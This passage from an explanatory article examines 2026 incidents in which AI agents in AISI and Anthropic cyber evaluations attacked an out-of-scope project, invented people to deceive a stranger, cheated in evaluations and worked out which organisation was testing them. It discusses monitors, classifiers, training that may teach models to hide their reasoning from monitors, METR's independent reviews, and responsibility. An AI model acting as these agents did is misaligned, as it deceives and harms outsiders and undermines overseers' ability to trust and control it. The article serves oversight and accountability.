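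Another partial answer, from Anthropic's rules for partners, is to tell the monitor which targets are in scope. The monitor can then check a target against that list, regardless of what the agent believes is real. The myNetwork project wasn't on AISI's list, so a monitor with that list could have stopped the attack without determining whether the project's maintainer existed. Ordinary work rarely comes with such a list, so this answer suits tests best.

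Anthropic reports better results for monitors that act during a run. Its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the safeguards in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents, knowing what they had to catch, so they may not work as well on incidents that look different.

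Penalizing a model in training whenever a monitor flags it may also teach the model to avoid being flagged while continuing to misbehave. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this. Before the incidents, it had also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. A developer that wants to use the chain of thought as evidence has to avoid correcting it directly, even when it finds motivated reasoning there.

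### METR's reviews

AISI and Anthropic have both asked METR for an independent view. AISI is giving it the July transcripts. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR covering Anthropic's own four incidents. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

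Those eight weeks should have ended in early November, but as of early December METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on either AISI's incident or Anthropic's. On 20 October, METR staff published a different review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

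Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews much as employees can. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before this arrangement and didn't benefit from it.

METR could use AISI's transcripts to report how many of Mythos 5's nine out-of-scope runs had the faulty prompt, which would show how much of the behaviour AISI's mistake might explain. If its access extends to Anthropic's training records, it could also test AISI's suggestion that training rewarded convenient conclusions.

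### Who is responsible?

AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Its own publications show that it also had some warning. In April, it described an agent that worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it, despite AISI's countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On 23 July, it published early lessons from trying to defeat the internal monitors of leading AI companies. That work left AISI well placed to notice that its own evaluation needed a monitor. But AISI did not predict in any of these publications that an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger.

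Anthropic supplied the model and knew that outside testers ran it without the usual safeguards. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April, but says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Neither failure excuses the other. A bank that writes a careless contract is responsible for the contract, but the agency is still responsible for the man it sent. Which reading is correct affects how much each organisation has to change, but AISI would have needed to monitor even a well-behaved model, and Anthropic would need to correct Mythos 5's reasoning even if every evaluator had a perfect sandbox.

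Both also owe outsiders prompt disclosure, which has already done some good. OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, disclosed the findings and encouraged other labs to search their own transcripts.

Coverage of the July tests has given less attention to legal responsibility. The Record reports that this summer's disclosures raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment. Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the activity, but doesn't discuss who would have been liable if the malicious code had reached myNetwork's users.

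Forkast reports that US legislator Ted Lieu said AISI's findings added urgency to the AI Kill Switch Act, which he is sponsoring with a colleague named Moran. A kill switch alone would have made little difference in July, because AISI could already turn its agents off but didn't know it needed to.
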